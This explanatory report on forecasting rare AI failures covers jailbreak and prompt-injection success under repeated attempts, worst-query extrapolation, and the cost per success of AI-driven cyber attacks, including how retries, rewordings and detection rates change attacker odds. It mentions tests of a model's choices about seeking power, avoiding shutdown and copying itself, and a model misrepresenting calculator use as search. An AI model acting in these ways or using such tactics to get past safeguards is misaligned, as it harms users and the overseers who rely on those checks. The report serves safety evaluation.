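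They also fitted a beta-binomial model at 64 trials. In three of the four cases, it overestimated the unsolved share at 1,000 attempts by between 6% and 43%, the same direction of error that Feng and colleagues found. In the fourth, a set of school mathematics problems, it predicted that one problem in 100,000 would remain unsolved, but the true share was about 200 times that. A single problem, solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts, accounted for the whole difference, since the AI model solved every other problem more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve fitted to 126 easy problems and one very hard one will tend to miss the hard one. The error in pass@1000 is only a fifth of a percentage point, so it matters mainly to someone counting the remaining failures.

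For a safety test, the more important gap is at p = 0. A Beta distribution puts no task at exactly zero, so its forecast always approaches 100% as k grows. But some tasks may be impossible for a given attack, for instance if a filter blocks every version of the request. 100 failures aren't enough to distinguish such a task from one with p = 0.1%, and even 10,000 may not be enough to rule out a smaller positive rate. Llama 3 70B failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 programming problems. If those 87 have p = 0, 71% of the problems remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. If they have tiny positive rates, the figure is nearer 68%.

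Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests never succeeds and the per-attempt success rates of the rest follow a Beta distribution. The forecast then levels off at 1 − π. This is more realistic, but the evaluator has to estimate π from the requests with no observed successes, for which the data are least informative.

Further training can create such tasks. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. On each of two competition problems, the original model succeeded in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it succeeded 105 times on one and never on the other. Between 2% and 3% of the problems the original model could solve collapsed in this way, usually because the trained model kept returning to the same wrong answer. Evaluators should therefore not carry α and β over from one version of a model to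 the next. Yang also compared forecasts fitted at 256 samples with direct measurements at 4,096. The forecasts were accurate near 256 but limited in the same way further out, because 256 samples are too few to measure success rates much below one in 256.

All of these methods assume that p stays fixed while the attacker keeps trying. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who revise their approach after each failure. If a method forecasts an 89% chance of success within 1,000 attempts, the chance could therefore be higher for an attacker who learns along the way, as CAISI's red-teamers did.

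### Three figures for Claude Opus 4.5

The Decoder's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 (4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred) allow a small test of the model. The unbroken share fell from 66.4% after ten attempts to 37% after a hundred. Dividing the second share by the first gives 0.557, which equals 10^(−α) when α is about 0.25.

Extending that power law back to one attempt gives a success rate of −19%, but the approximation is not meant for so few attempts, so a fair comparison uses the exact product. A Beta distribution with α = 0.28 and β = 3.4 passes through the last two figures. Its mean, 7.6%, is the predicted success rate for one attempt, which is higher than the measured 4.7%.

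Fitting the first two figures and predicting the third is closer to what an evaluator would do, but the result is less accurate. This fit has α of about 1.15 and β of about 23, and it predicts 85% within 100 attempts, while the measured figure was 63%. The 22-point error is much larger than those Feng and colleagues report, partly because they had success counts for every request and this fit uses only two averages.

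A cruder model does better. Suppose that 37% of the goals never fall and that the rest all have p = 7.5%. This gives 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, which matches all three figures to within half a point. The two models disagree about what comes next:

| Attempts | Measured | Beta fitted to the last two figures | 37% never fall, the rest at 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 33.6% | 34.1% |
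| 100 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 81% | 63% |

The better fit doesn't prove that 37% of the goals are safe. If those goals had p = 0.01% instead of zero, the success rate at 100 attempts would rise by less than half a point, too little to notice. At 1,000 attempts it would be 67%, and at 10,000 it would be 86%. There is also a reason to expect some goals to withstand every attempt in this test. Anthropic's partner Gray Swan drew the attacks from a fixed pool, so if nothing in the pool works on a goal, repeated draws won't work either, though a new attack might.

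Singh and Singh's simplest bound, which assumes no distribution, puts the unbroken share at 1,000 attempts between 0.37^10 and 0.37. For Opus 4.5, this means a success rate between 63% and 99.995%, before allowing for sampling error.

Newer models have lower attack success rates, but forecasts for them are no more certain. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time on one attempt and 5.5% within 15. A Beta distribution of success rates across goals that matches both figures predicts about 32% within 1,000 attempts. A distribution in which attacks never succeed on some goals and succeed at one shared rate on the rest also matches both figures, but it predicts 11%. Rounding in the published figures widens the range further.

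An evaluator can decide between such forecasts at modest expense by running more attempts on a few of the goals that were not reached in the first 100. If the Beta fit for Opus 4.5 is right, each of these goals has about a 47% chance of being reached in the next 900 attempts, and the chance that ten of them all remain unreached is about 1 in 600. Testing ten goals would take at most 9,000 further attempts, and fewer if the evaluator stops at the first confirmed success on each goal. If none of the ten is reached, the Beta forecast is almost certainly too high for this pool of attacks. If four or five are reached, the evaluator has direct evidence that the goals which looked safe at 100 attempts only needed more attempts.

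## Forecasting rare failures across a whole deployment

A chatbot's developer also has to worry about repetition across different queries. Millions of people use the model, and even if it answers each query only once, it may handle one of them very badly. A test set of a thousand queries will probably not include that one.

### One query many times, or many queries once

Suppose two models have the same average failure rate, 0.005% per reply. Model A has that rate on every query. Model B fails half the time on one query in 10,000 and never fails on the others. The table gives the chance of at least one failure.

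| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 replies to one randomly chosen query | 39% | 0.01% |
| One reply to each of 10,000 random queries | 39% | 39% |

The first row uses the pass@k formula for repeated attempts on one query. In the second row, each reply is to a new random query, so only the average rate matters, as it did for an attacker who moves to a new target after every attempt. The two models are therefore equally risky across a deployment.

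The hard part is estimating the average failure rate. If an evaluator samples 100 replies to each of 1,000 random queries, model A will fail about five times. Model B has a 90% chance of not failing at all, because the test set probably contains none of the queries it fails on. Sampling more replies per query would not help with that.

Real models usually fall between these extremes. Many queries have a small but nonzero failure rate, and evaluators can measure how fast the highest rates rise as they test more queries.

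### A line through the ten highest scores

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate the rise in risk under repeated attempts to deployments much larger than the test. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows some unwanted behaviour. Two queries may each get ten harmless replies in a test even if their elicitation probabilities are one in a thousand and one in a billion. An evaluator can measure the difference by sampling many replies. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, the evaluator can instead calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

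The method uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set. A typical query's probability is often so low that it adds almost nothing to the risk, and it is a poor guide to the highest probabilities.

With 1,000 test queries, the calculation goes as follows. Each elicitation probability p first becomes a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p and keeps tiny probabilities apart. The evaluator then ranks the scores. About i in 1,001 queries should score at least as high as the i-th highest, so the top ten run from roughly the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%. Calling this share S, the evaluator fits a straight line to the ten points by least squares:

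log S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. In a deployment of m queries, the worst one should be roughly a one-in-m query. Setting S = 1/m and solving for the score gives

ψ = −(log m + b) / a

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability. (The published formula has a minus sign in front of b, which does not follow from the line before it.)

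The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions. For one, the Gumbel family, log S is nearly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues chose this family partly by analogy with how a model's prediction error falls during training, then checked whether it worked.

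Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the one-in-1,000 query has a probability of 10^−4. The line through them has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, and each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent of the probability by two thirds.

| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
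| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

Ten scores don't determine the slope very precisely. If scores rise a third faster or slower than the line implies, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 query becomes 4.4% or 0.5%.

The shape of the tail is even harder to estimate. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, compared a model's toxicity scores under two conditions. The estimated shape parameter differed between the conditions by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts but by only 0.009 with 30,000, although the smaller samples had passed a test of fit. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the Gumbel shape, but their forecast will be biased if that assumption is wrong.

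### How far off the forecasts were

In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues studied requests for dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. A language model wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all of which are now old.

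They also tested for misaligned choices by asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The "queries" in this test were 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

Besides the worst query, they forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold and the chance that at least one reply in the whole deployment is a failure. This chance can be high even if no single query is dangerous, as with model A.

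The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
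| Dangerous information: at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is large for a release decision. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Larger test sets made the forecasts more accurate.

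Most of the results on dangerous information concern the probability of one fixed sentence, which excludes every other wording of the same answer. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies per query and counted those containing a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the worst of up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the deployment's worst query would be no worse than the test's gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. This is the most encouraging result in the paper because it is closest to what an evaluator wants to know, but the experiment covered the smallest deployments.

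None of the simulated deployments was more than about a thousand times as large as its test set. Jones and colleagues expect forecasts for billions of queries to need "only slightly more extrapolation". That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to 90,000 is about two factors of ten, while going from 1,000 to a billion is six, so the line would have to stay straight three times as far.

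### Measuring a one-in-10,000 chance with 500 samples

The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each test query, and estimating a very small probability by direct sampling takes many replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce that number. They sample replies from a copy of the model altered to refuse less often. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

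Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the copy does so half the time, so that each harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely from the copy. About 250 of 500 samples from the copy will be harmful. Counting each as 1/5,000 gives a total of 0.05, and dividing by the 500 samples gives the original's rate of one in 10,000. If the evaluator took 500 samples from the original instead, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful replies.

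In practice the ratio varies between replies, and the estimate is noisy if a few ratios are very large. Angell and colleagues therefore choose the alteration that best balances frequent harmful replies against closeness to the original. On five small open models, their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The method can fail if the copy rarely produces a kind of harmful reply that the original produces. Most runs will then miss such replies and give too low an estimate, while an occasional run will catch one and give far too high an estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid it by sampling only from the original model and repeatedly moving effort to the half-written replies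 that seem most likely to end in a failure. Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

Angell and colleagues found that many harmful requests had a small probability of getting a harmful answer. They sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled replies was harmful for 74%. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automatic judge scored the replies, and its mistakes could account for some of those counted as harmful.

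### A forecast for new wordings

Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewordings, which were not meant as attacks, often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, rewording raised it from about one in a million to 19%. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about how a model will reply to the next person who asks for the same thing.

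The researchers split the 7,725 rewordings at random, using 30% as test queries to forecast the other 70%. They wanted the chance that at least one of m new queries has an elicitation probability above a threshold τ. If F is the share of test queries at or below τ, the forecast is

1 − F^m

This is the pass@k formula with queries in place of attempts and 1 − F in place of p.

The forecasts closely matched the results, but the test was easy. With a random split, the chance that all 25 rewordings of a request end up among the deployment queries is 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500. Almost every "unseen" query was therefore a new wording of a request already in the test set. Keeping all rewordings of a request in the same set would have better tested how well the forecasts work on new subjects.

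The formula also has no fitted tail, so if no test query exceeds τ, then F = 1 and the forecast is zero for a deployment of any size. With about 2,300 test queries, the true share above τ could still be as high as 0.13% at 95% confidence. At that rate, the 5,400 deployment queries would almost certainly include at least one above τ.

The two methods would work well together, since importance sampling could supply accurate probabilities for the ten-point line. Angell and colleagues suggest this combination, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests it for its own estimator. Neither method can supply queries missing from the test set.

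### When a kind of query is missing

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Even then, a small test set can lack a rare kind of query that a large deployment will probably contain. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, built a test in which one especially dangerous kind made up 0.32% of prompts. A set of 44 test prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line fitted to the top scores describes only the common prompts, and using more of those scores or fitting a different curve doesn't help.

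They also tried the ten-point line on real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The behaviour they tested for was a reply that began with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

Those test sets were smaller than any Jones and colleagues used, and picking the worst size makes the errors look larger. In a separate analysis of one of the models, with deployments ten times as large as the test set, forecasts of a similar score were on average too low with 1,000 test prompts, about right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. The forecasts didn't steadily improve with more data, and because the error changed direction, an evaluator can't correct them by assuming they are always too low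 or always too high.

A developer can make the test more realistic by using real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. The failure rates they measured were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test software and the live product, so a realistic test has to match the software as well as the queries.

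Counting failures also stops working when they are too rare. As Williams and colleagues point out, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a million simulated ones. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, yet a billion real conversations would produce about a hundred such failures. Fitting a tail to realistic queries could address both problems, but the result would still hold only for that mix of queries. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) found that tail probabilities varied substantially with the source of the prompts, and they warn against treating their figures as rates in actual use.

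### An actor who searches for the worst query

The forecast treats the worst query as the highest of m random draws. This is reasonable for ordinary users, who come across it by accident, but a determined actor searches for it. Angell and colleagues' rewordings show how much even a mild search can increase the risk. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply in 100 tries to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% when the researchers used the most dangerous of the 25 rewordings.

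The researchers already knew which rewording was the most dangerous. An actor who did not know could try each of the 25 wordings 100 times, for a total of 2,500 attempts, or drop unpromising wordings early. Actors who learn from failures can also write queries that no random draw would produce.

For such an actor, an accurate forecast is a lower bound on how bad a query the actor can find, but not an upper bound. Someone who can generate the same kinds of queries can always send m of them at random, so a good search should find a query at least as bad. For ordinary users the forecast is an estimate, not a bound, and Jones and colleagues list adding a measure of uncertainty as future work.

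Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they study only adversaries who don't adapt, and they leave changes in the mix of queries to later research. They also argue that searching for bad queries during a test can find failures too rare to matter in use and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. This is a good reason to use both forecasting and searching, because forecasting estimates how often failures will happen by chance and searching shows what someone can achieve on purpose.

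The two risks combine when someone publishes a query that can cause a failure. The one-in-100,000 query from the worked example produces a failure 1.7% of the time, so it causes about 1.7 failures in every ten million queries. If people copy it until it makes up one query in 1,000, it causes about 170 failures in the same number of queries. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and updating the forecast as queries change. That would help a developer notice the copying, but only after someone had found the query.

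## Cyber tests priced by the cost of a success

The attempt budgets of 10, 100 or 1,000 in the earlier cases were mostly assumptions. When an attacker runs an AI agent against computer systems, the number of attempts can depend on what the attacker can afford, because each attempt uses paid computing. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that cyber evaluations report the expected cost per success alongside the success rate. The cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed.

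The two examples from Irregular, a security company, come from its own tests of a leading model. On a challenge about a misused cryptographic scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs, at an average cost of $3.81 per run. On a challenge about moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs, at $40.18 per run. The expected cost per success is $224 for the first and $965 for the second, so the challenge with the higher success rate is more than four times as expensive to solve.

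Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when a success costs this little. The company sells evaluations, so it stands to gain from its advice to spend more on them when more damage is at stake. That doesn't affect the arithmetic, but the prices cover only running the model. They leave out the work of building the agent and any defences a real target would have.

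### From a success rate to a price

Let N be the average number of independent attempts an actor needs to get one success. The actor always makes the first attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, which puts the actor back at the start with N more attempts to expect. So

N = 1 + (1 − p)N

and therefore N = 1/p. If an attempt costs c on average, the expected cost per success is c/p.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, had already derived this ratio for questions in mathematics and general knowledge. The ratio, which they call cost-of-pass, is infinite if a model never succeeds. They calculate it separately for each problem and compare the lowest cost-of-pass among the models with the cost of hiring an expert.

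The expected cost per success needs to be calculated separately for each task because p varies between tasks. Suppose each attempt costs $1 on the earlier pair of tasks, which have success rates of 9.9% and 0.1%. If an evaluator pools equal numbers of attempts on both, the expected cost per success is $20, but it is about $10 for the easy task and $1,000 for the hard one. The pooled figure suits an attacker who spreads attempts evenly over both tasks and doesn't care which one they solve.

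If each attempt costs c dollars, an actor with a budget of B dollars can make k = B/c attempts, rounded down, and the pass@k formula gives the chance of at least one success. The formula is better justified here than for a benchmark average because each of Irregular's rates comes from repeated runs of a single challenge.

| Budget | Cryptography challenge: attempts | Chance of success | Network challenge: attempts | Chance of success |
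|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 26 | 36% | 2 | 8% |
| $300 | 78 | 74% | 7 | 26% |
| $1,000 | 262 | 99% | 24 | 64% |
| $3,000 | 787 | over 99.9% | 74 | 96% |

An actor whose budget equals the expected cost has about a 63% chance of success, because the average includes long runs of failures that cost far more. A 95% chance requires about three times the expected cost, or $667 for the first challenge and $2,853 for the second.

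A cost estimate based on a few successes is very uncertain. Irregular doesn't state how many runs it made, but its 4.16% success rate is consistent with one success in 24. If that was the result, the Wilson interval for p runs from 0.7% to 20%, and the expected cost per success could be between about $200 and $5,400.

If a model never succeeds, Irregular wants evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, because failure after $10,000 of attempts is more informative than failure after $2. The spending also sets a lower limit on the price of a success. After n failures in a row at a cost of c each, the 95% upper limit on the success rate p is at most 3/n, so the expected cost per success is at least nc/3, a third of the money spent. If $10,000 of attempts have all failed, a success therefore costs at least about $3,300 on average, while after $2 of failed attempts it might cost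 only 67 cents. These limits apply to further attempts of the same kind, and a better agent could succeed for less.

Irregular also describes a success rate of zero as a likely capability threshold, while any rate above zero has to be judged by the cost of a success. But a hundred failures in a row could result from either a rate of zero or a small positive one.

The price also changes over time. Irregular notes that a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests reporting token counts as well as dollars. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and companies charge by the token. If a model became a hundred times cheaper and improved in no other way, an attack that now costs $100,000 would cost $1,000.

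### Many targets or one

Irregular distinguishes two kinds of attacker. The first is a group with limited resources that tries many systems, can retry without much consequence and needs only an occasional success. If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, a budget of B dollars buys this group an average of Bp/c successes. At the network challenge's cost per success, $10,000 would buy about ten. Only the ratio of success rate to cost matters, so a model that succeeds half as often at a quarter of the cost gives this attacker twice as many successes for the same money.

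The second is a skilled attacker, often backed by a state, who wants to get into one particular system. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, or permanently close the route. Such an attacker could easily afford a thousand attempts but may get only one or two.

To have a 90% chance of at least one success, an attacker needs a per-attempt success rate of 90% with one attempt, 68% with two, 54% with three and 2.3% with a hundred. At the cryptography challenge's 1.7% rate, three attempts give only a 5% chance, even though the challenge looks cheap at $224.

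A test for the second attacker should therefore report success within one, two or three attempts. Raising p from 50% to 90% barely changes pass@100, and it cuts the price per success by less than half if the cost of an attempt stays the same. For someone who gets one attempt, it cuts the chance of failure from 50% to 10%. Irregular accepts that its measure is a poor guide in this case.

### When a failure can end the campaign

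Most attackers are between these two. They can retry, but each failure carries some risk that a defender or the model's provider will block them.

Let d be the probability that a failed attempt ends the campaign, and let E be the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails without consequence, and the attacker is back at the start. So

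E = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)E

which gives

E = p / (p + d − pd)

This is a slightly different form of the formula given at the start for an attacker who risks exclusion. With p = 1% and d = 5%, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is 0.01/0.0595, or 17%, compared with 100% for an attacker who could never be stopped.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
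| 0.1% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% | 99% |
| 5% | 17% | 69% | 95% |
| 20% | 5% | 36% | 83% |

When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the ratio of p to d. Doubling d, the chance of detection after a failure, then helps the defender about as much as halving p, the attack's success rate. When p is 50%, detection after a failure doesn't help much, because half of all campaigns succeed on the first attempt.

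Detection also limits how much an attacker gains by paying for more attempts. With p = 1% and d = 5%, a campaign lasts 17 attempts on average. An attacker who can afford a hundred attempts has about a 17% chance of success, compared with 63% without detection.

The formula assumes that d is constant. A monitoring system that looks for repeated attempts would make d rise as failures accumulate, which is worst for attackers who rely on many cheap attempts.

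If the attacker can come back after a ban, detection becomes an additional cost. Getting one success at p = 1% takes 99 failures on average, and at d = 5% about five of them lead to bans. If a replacement account costs b dollars, the expected cost per success is

c/p + b × d(1 − p)/p

With attempts at $1 each, bans raise the price of a success from $100 to about $125 if a new account costs $5, and to $595 if a new account costs $100. Bans therefore deter this attacker only if accounts are hard to replace. For an attacker with only one guarded system to target, a new account can't restore lost access to that system.

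### One long run or many short ones

So far each attempt has had a fixed cost, but the cost depends on how long the evaluator lets a run continue. In Irregular's network challenge, successful runs cost an average of $7.15 because the agent stopped once it reached the goal, while failed runs continued to the limit of 1,000 steps and cost about $42. If every success came before a run had cost $10, a $10 limit would have kept all the successes and cut the expected cost of a success from $965 to at most about $240.

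A low token limit can also hide successes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular tested leading models on subsets of their private cyber tasks with much higher limits than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit increased the average success rate by a roughly constant number of percentage points. Even at 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

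Some of that 8% may come simply from using more tokens. Five fresh runs of 10 million tokens would use as many as one run of 50 million, and they might have solved some of the same tasks.

AISI illustrates the danger of short tests with the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. An actor could instead use the 50 million tokens for 25 runs of 2 million each. If each short run has an independent 5% chance of success on the same task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 72%, so the short runs look far better than the single long run.

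But the 5% is an average over tasks, so 72% is an upper limit. If the short runs always solve the same tasks, 25 of them still solve only 5% of tasks, far below the long run's 30%. AISI's agents solved some tasks only late in a run, which is a reason to expect less than 72%.

The same illustration shows how run length affects the cost of a success. The table assumes that the success rate rises by the same amount each time the allowance doubles between AISI's two figures, and that every run uses its full allowance.

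| Tokens per run | Success per run | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million |
| 3 million | 8% | 37 million |
| 10 million | 18% | 57 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million |

As runs get longer, the price of a success falls at first, because very short runs rarely succeed, and then rises, because longer runs mostly prolong failures. AISI and Irregular found this dip in their own data and suggest that evaluators use it to choose a limit. That works for estimating what an attacker with many targets would pay. But most of the successes at the cheapest length come from the easier tasks, so an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do also needs longer runs, to include tasks that the model can solve only with more time.

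McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the two approaches at equal total token budgets. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks, and split each budget of 5 to 30 million tokens in different ways.

| Benchmark | One run with the whole budget | At least one success in ten runs with a tenth each |
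|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| Terminal-Bench (work on a command line) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Ten short runs did better on average than one long run on every benchmark, but the size of the gain varied widely. It was largest on the two benchmarks where the model only has to answer a question. On the three where the model works step by step with tools, the short runs overtook the long run only near the top of the tested range, because each short run needed enough tokens to make progress.

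The advantage of short runs was also smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, three of the newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, though that part of the test had only 12 problems. If this trend continues, tests that use many short runs will increasingly understate what new models can do.

These "single" runs included retries, because the model could submit up to 999 answers in each one. In half of the runs, it learned whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the average success rate by 17 percentage points. An evaluator who counts each run as one attempt would therefore report a different value of p for the same behaviour than an attacker who counts each submission.

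McFadyen and colleagues left cyber tasks out of this comparison, so it doesn't settle the choice between one run and 25 in AISI's illustration. In their separate data on 71 of AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Those tasks also require many steps with tools, so the small gains on the software benchmarks are probably the better guide.

To compare short and long attempts fairly, an evaluator has to run the short attempts separately, with the smaller token budget, rather than score only the first part of each long run. In a review of capability metrics, the research group METR points out that an agent's strategy may depend on the budget it expects. An agent that expects 50 million tokens may spend the first 2 million on groundwork that an agent with only 2 million would skip.

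### Retrying one step at a time

Many cyber operations have several steps that must all succeed. If there are five and each works half the time, one pass through all of them succeeds with probability 0.5^5, or 3%. Five complete passes give a 15% chance of at least one success.

Now suppose the attacker can retry a failed step without starting over. With five tries at each step, a step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5^5, or 96.9%, and all five steps succeed with probability 0.969^5, or 85%. An attacker who retries each step until it works needs ten tries on average, compared with 62 for one who has to return to the first step after every failure.

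Whether an attacker can save progress affects how much protection a series of barriers provides. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on a model family it released in July, argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers throughout the chain. If there are five barriers that each stop half of all attempts, and any failure sends the attacker back to the start, each run has a 3% chance of getting through. An attacker who can save progress and try each barrier up to five times has an 85% chance.

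To retry this way, the attacker must be able to tell which step failed and return to the state just before it. If each failed attempt at a step has a 5% chance of being detected and ending the campaign, and the attacker otherwise retries without limit, the chance of completing all five steps is 78%. If the chance of detection is 20%, the chance of completing all five falls to 40%.

In a long simulated attack, small differences in reliability at each step lead to large differences in how often a model completes the whole attack. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, completed it in seven of ten attempts, and its predecessor GPT-5.5 completed it in two. If all steps were equally hard, these results would correspond to success rates per step of 98.9% and 95.1%. Those rates include retries, since an agent can attempt a step again within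 a run when its first approach fails.

### How OpenAI counts attempts

OpenAI rates the danger of its models under its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can, without human help, produce working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from start to finish. Neither definition includes a number of attempts or a price, so the designers of each test choose what to measure.

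| Test | System card | Attempts per task | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | GPT-5.6 | 3 | Average success of a single attempt |
| ExploitBench | GPT-5.6 | 5 | Everything that any attempt achieved |
| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | Full credit if any attempt fully succeeds, otherwise as above |
| SRE-Bench | GPT-6 Astra | 4 | Both the average and success in any of the four |
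| The Last Ones (run by AISI) | GPT-5.6 | 10 | Number of successful attempts |

Two tests in the GPT-5.6 card bear on the High level. In one of them, CVE-Bench, the model attacks web applications with real flaws inside a closed test environment. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges and averaged the results of three attempts at each. It explains that consistency affects both the cost of finding flaws and the chance of evading systems that look for repeated attempts. The average therefore suits an attacker with few chances but understates the risk from one with many. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts could succeed at least once in three attempts on up to 66% of the challenges, so whether it crosses a threshold between those figures could depend on which one is used.

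The other test was a set of 63 security puzzles, chosen because an earlier model rarely solved them. OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts each puzzle got. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%, which is probably an average over several attempts, because solving a whole number of the 63 puzzles can't produce that score. The score is so high that counting a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded, instead of averaging the attempts, is very unlikely to have changed the High rating.

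For the Critical level, OpenAI looked for any success. In campaigns lasting several days, GPT-5.6 Sol searched widely used, well-protected software for flaws, pursuing many leads in parallel. The model found promising flaws but never produced a complete working attack, which OpenAI treated as evidence against a Critical rating. Counting any success is cautious, but how reassuring a failure is depends on how much OpenAI spent, and the card doesn't report total spending, which we would need to calculate a minimum price for a success.

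Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave a model a Critical rating for the first time. OpenAI had retired both tests for the High level because models now solved nearly everything in them. It replaced them with harder benchmarks and trials in which experts supervised the model without helping it. Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also broke into a well-protected operating system kernel within 12 hours.

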